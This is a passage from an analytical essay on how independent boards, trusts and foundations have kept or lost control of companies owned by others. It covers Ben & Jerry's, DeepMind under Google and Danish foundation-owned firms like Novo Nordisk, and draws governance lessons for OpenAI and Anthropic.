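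Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. According to Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*, co-founder Ben Cohen called the appointments improper, while a company spokeswoman said they gave the company the governance that the merger agreement requires. A spokesperson told Food Processing (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*, 2026) that the brand had recently criticized the Trump administration over postal voting and campaigned under the slogan "Fudge Fascism". The company can still be outspoken on topics its owner accepts, but the dispute is over who decides when the owner objects.

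By October, Cohen and his co-founder Jerry Greenfield were exploring a deal to make the company employee-owned. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand*.

OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust have a stronger legal position than the Ben & Jerry's directors, because each holds special stock with rights set out in the company's charter and can sue as a stockholder. At Ben & Jerry's, the parent owned all the stock and could rewrite the bylaws. An AI company's managers might still copy Magnum's method of unseating directors by adding new qualifications, because Delaware lets bylaws set qualifications for directors. A charter could prevent this by stating that no new qualification can unseat a director chosen by the independent body.

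### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind is the closest of these cases in subject, since it was already an AI developer when Google bought it in 2014, but the public knows least about its terms. According to press reports, Google agreed to create an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that the two companies had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that would put the ethics board in control of any AGI DeepMind built. Neither company published the agreement, and Google never named the board's members.

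As far as is known, no outside body had the right to enforce these promises. The reported agreement also depended on someone deciding when DeepMind had built AGI, a problem that later arose in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for more independence. They proposed a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control powerful AI, the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021. Google ended the talks that spring without agreeing. DeepMind had little to bargain with except its researchers' willingness to leave. It lost £477 million in 2019, according to its accounts, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. Google could reasonably ask why it should pay for a laboratory it would no longer control. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

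DeepMind's founders tried to win independence after selling the company. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's founders kept their controlling rights when they took outside money, so an investor would have to persuade them to give those rights up. DeepMind also had a single owner to pay for its research, while OpenAI and Anthropic have customers and several competing funders.

### Foundations that own companies

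Denmark has many companies controlled by foundations, which have no owners of their own. The best known is Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's holding company has about 28% of the stock but 77% of the votes. Most of those votes come from A shares, which make up about 24% of the stock and carry ten times as many votes each as B shares. Outside investors own most of Novo Nordisk but cannot outvote the foundation.

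The Danish Business Authority supervises such foundations and can dismiss directors who neglect their duties. A founder who gives a company to a foundation can't take it back.

Research on these companies is encouraging, although much of it measures business success. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn found that Danish foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often than other Danish companies and borrowed less. The same research group put the chance of surviving 40 years at about 60% for foundation-owned companies and 10% for others.

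Part of that gap probably exists because founders give away companies that have already lasted for years. If 30 of every 100 new companies last 20 years and 12 last 40, a company donated when it is 20 years old has a 40% chance (12 / 30) of lasting to 40 even if the foundation does nothing for it, compared with 12% for a new company.

Foundation ownership does not seem to cost investors much. Thomsen and Rose studied companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange in 2004 and found that foundation-owned ones performed at least as well as the rest. Hansmann and Thomsen later found that foundation-owned Danish companies did better when the foundation kept more distance from them, for example by having different people on its board. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, shares most of its directors with the company it controls. The Danish finding concerns profitability, so it is only indirect evidence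 about safety, but it suggests that a foundation's board can supervise a company without also running it.

Novo Nordisk came under financial strain in 2025, after competition from Eli Lilly helped cut its stock price by more than half. The company replaced its chief executive. In October its chair and six other directors announced they would leave, after the controlling foundation demanded a faster and wider change of the board than they wanted. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, then also became chair of the company. The foundation kept control through the strain and used it to push for a commercial recovery.

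Novo Nordisk's experience is a poor guide to whether a nonprofit would make a company give up profit for safety. Danish foundations often exist largely to keep a company strong, and some have done so in harmful industries. The Augustinus Foundation, for example, has long been a leading owner of a cigar maker. And unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Novo Nordisk can pay for its research out of sales.

### Enforcers, boundaries and money

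| Case | Outside enforcer | Protected domain | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncor | Texas utility commission | Precise: accounts, debts and dividends | Electricity customers |
| Foreign-owned defence contractors | Defense Department | Precise: classified information | Mostly government contracts |
| Ben & Jerry's | None apart from the courts | Mixed: a list of product and brand decisions, but an open-ended social mission | Its own sales, which its parent controls |
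| DeepMind | None known | Vague: AGI | Google |
| Novo Nordisk | Danish Business Authority | Broad: control of the whole company | Drug sales |

Precise contract terms alone did not protect Ben & Jerry's. Its merger agreement with Unilever named trademark licensing as something the board could prevent, but Unilever disposed of the brand's rights in the West Bank anyway. Unilever could argue that the wording restricted only the chief executive, not the owner. A regulator with authority over the sale might have settled that question before the deal closed, but the directors had to sue afterwards.

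Ben & Jerry's had its own revenue, but that wasn't enough either, because its parent controlled the cash and could withhold the foundation's share. By contrast, Oncor's independent directors could keep money inside the company. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a reserve, controlled by people whom investors do not appoint, that pays for safety work and several months of operations.

Five cases can't show which of the three conditions matters most, since Oncor and the defence contractors have all of them. But the agencies in those two cases also have continuing leverage over the owners. Texas regulates Oncor's rates and can refuse a later sale, and the Pentagon can withhold contracts every year. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had similar leverage over OpenAI only until its recapitalization closed.
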